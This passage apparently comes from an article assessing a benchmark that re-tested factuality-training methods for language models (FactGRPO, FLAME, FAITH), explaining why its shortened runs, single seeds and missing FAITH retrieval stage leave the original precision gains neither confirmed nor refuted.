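The FactGRPO test is too small to refute the original result. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original study, and they trained only low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights), while Chen and colleagues adjusted the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 during training, so the model had hardly begun to learn what the reward favoured. Amatya and colleagues accept that the run shows what a tenth of the training can do, not the limit of the method.

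The attempt in *Only Say What You Know* also found almost no gain in precision for Llama-3.1-8B, which somewhat strengthens the doubts about the 23.1-point gain. Neither study repeated the original training exactly, so that gain has been neither confirmed nor disproved.

The common benchmark has other limits. Amatya and colleagues trained with each method only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They used one model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models might respond differently. FLAME is supposed to learn from the model's own answers, but in this benchmark it learned partly from an older Llama model's answers.

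Amatya and colleagues wrote to the developers of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released code. Only FAITH's developers had replied by publication. They supplied the missing data for FAITH's final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved text, and confirmed that they had lost its settings for Llama 3. The data arrived too late for the experiments, so Amatya and colleagues tested FAITH without that stage. In the original study, the complete system had raised precision by about 10 points, compared with 1.2 points without retrieval.
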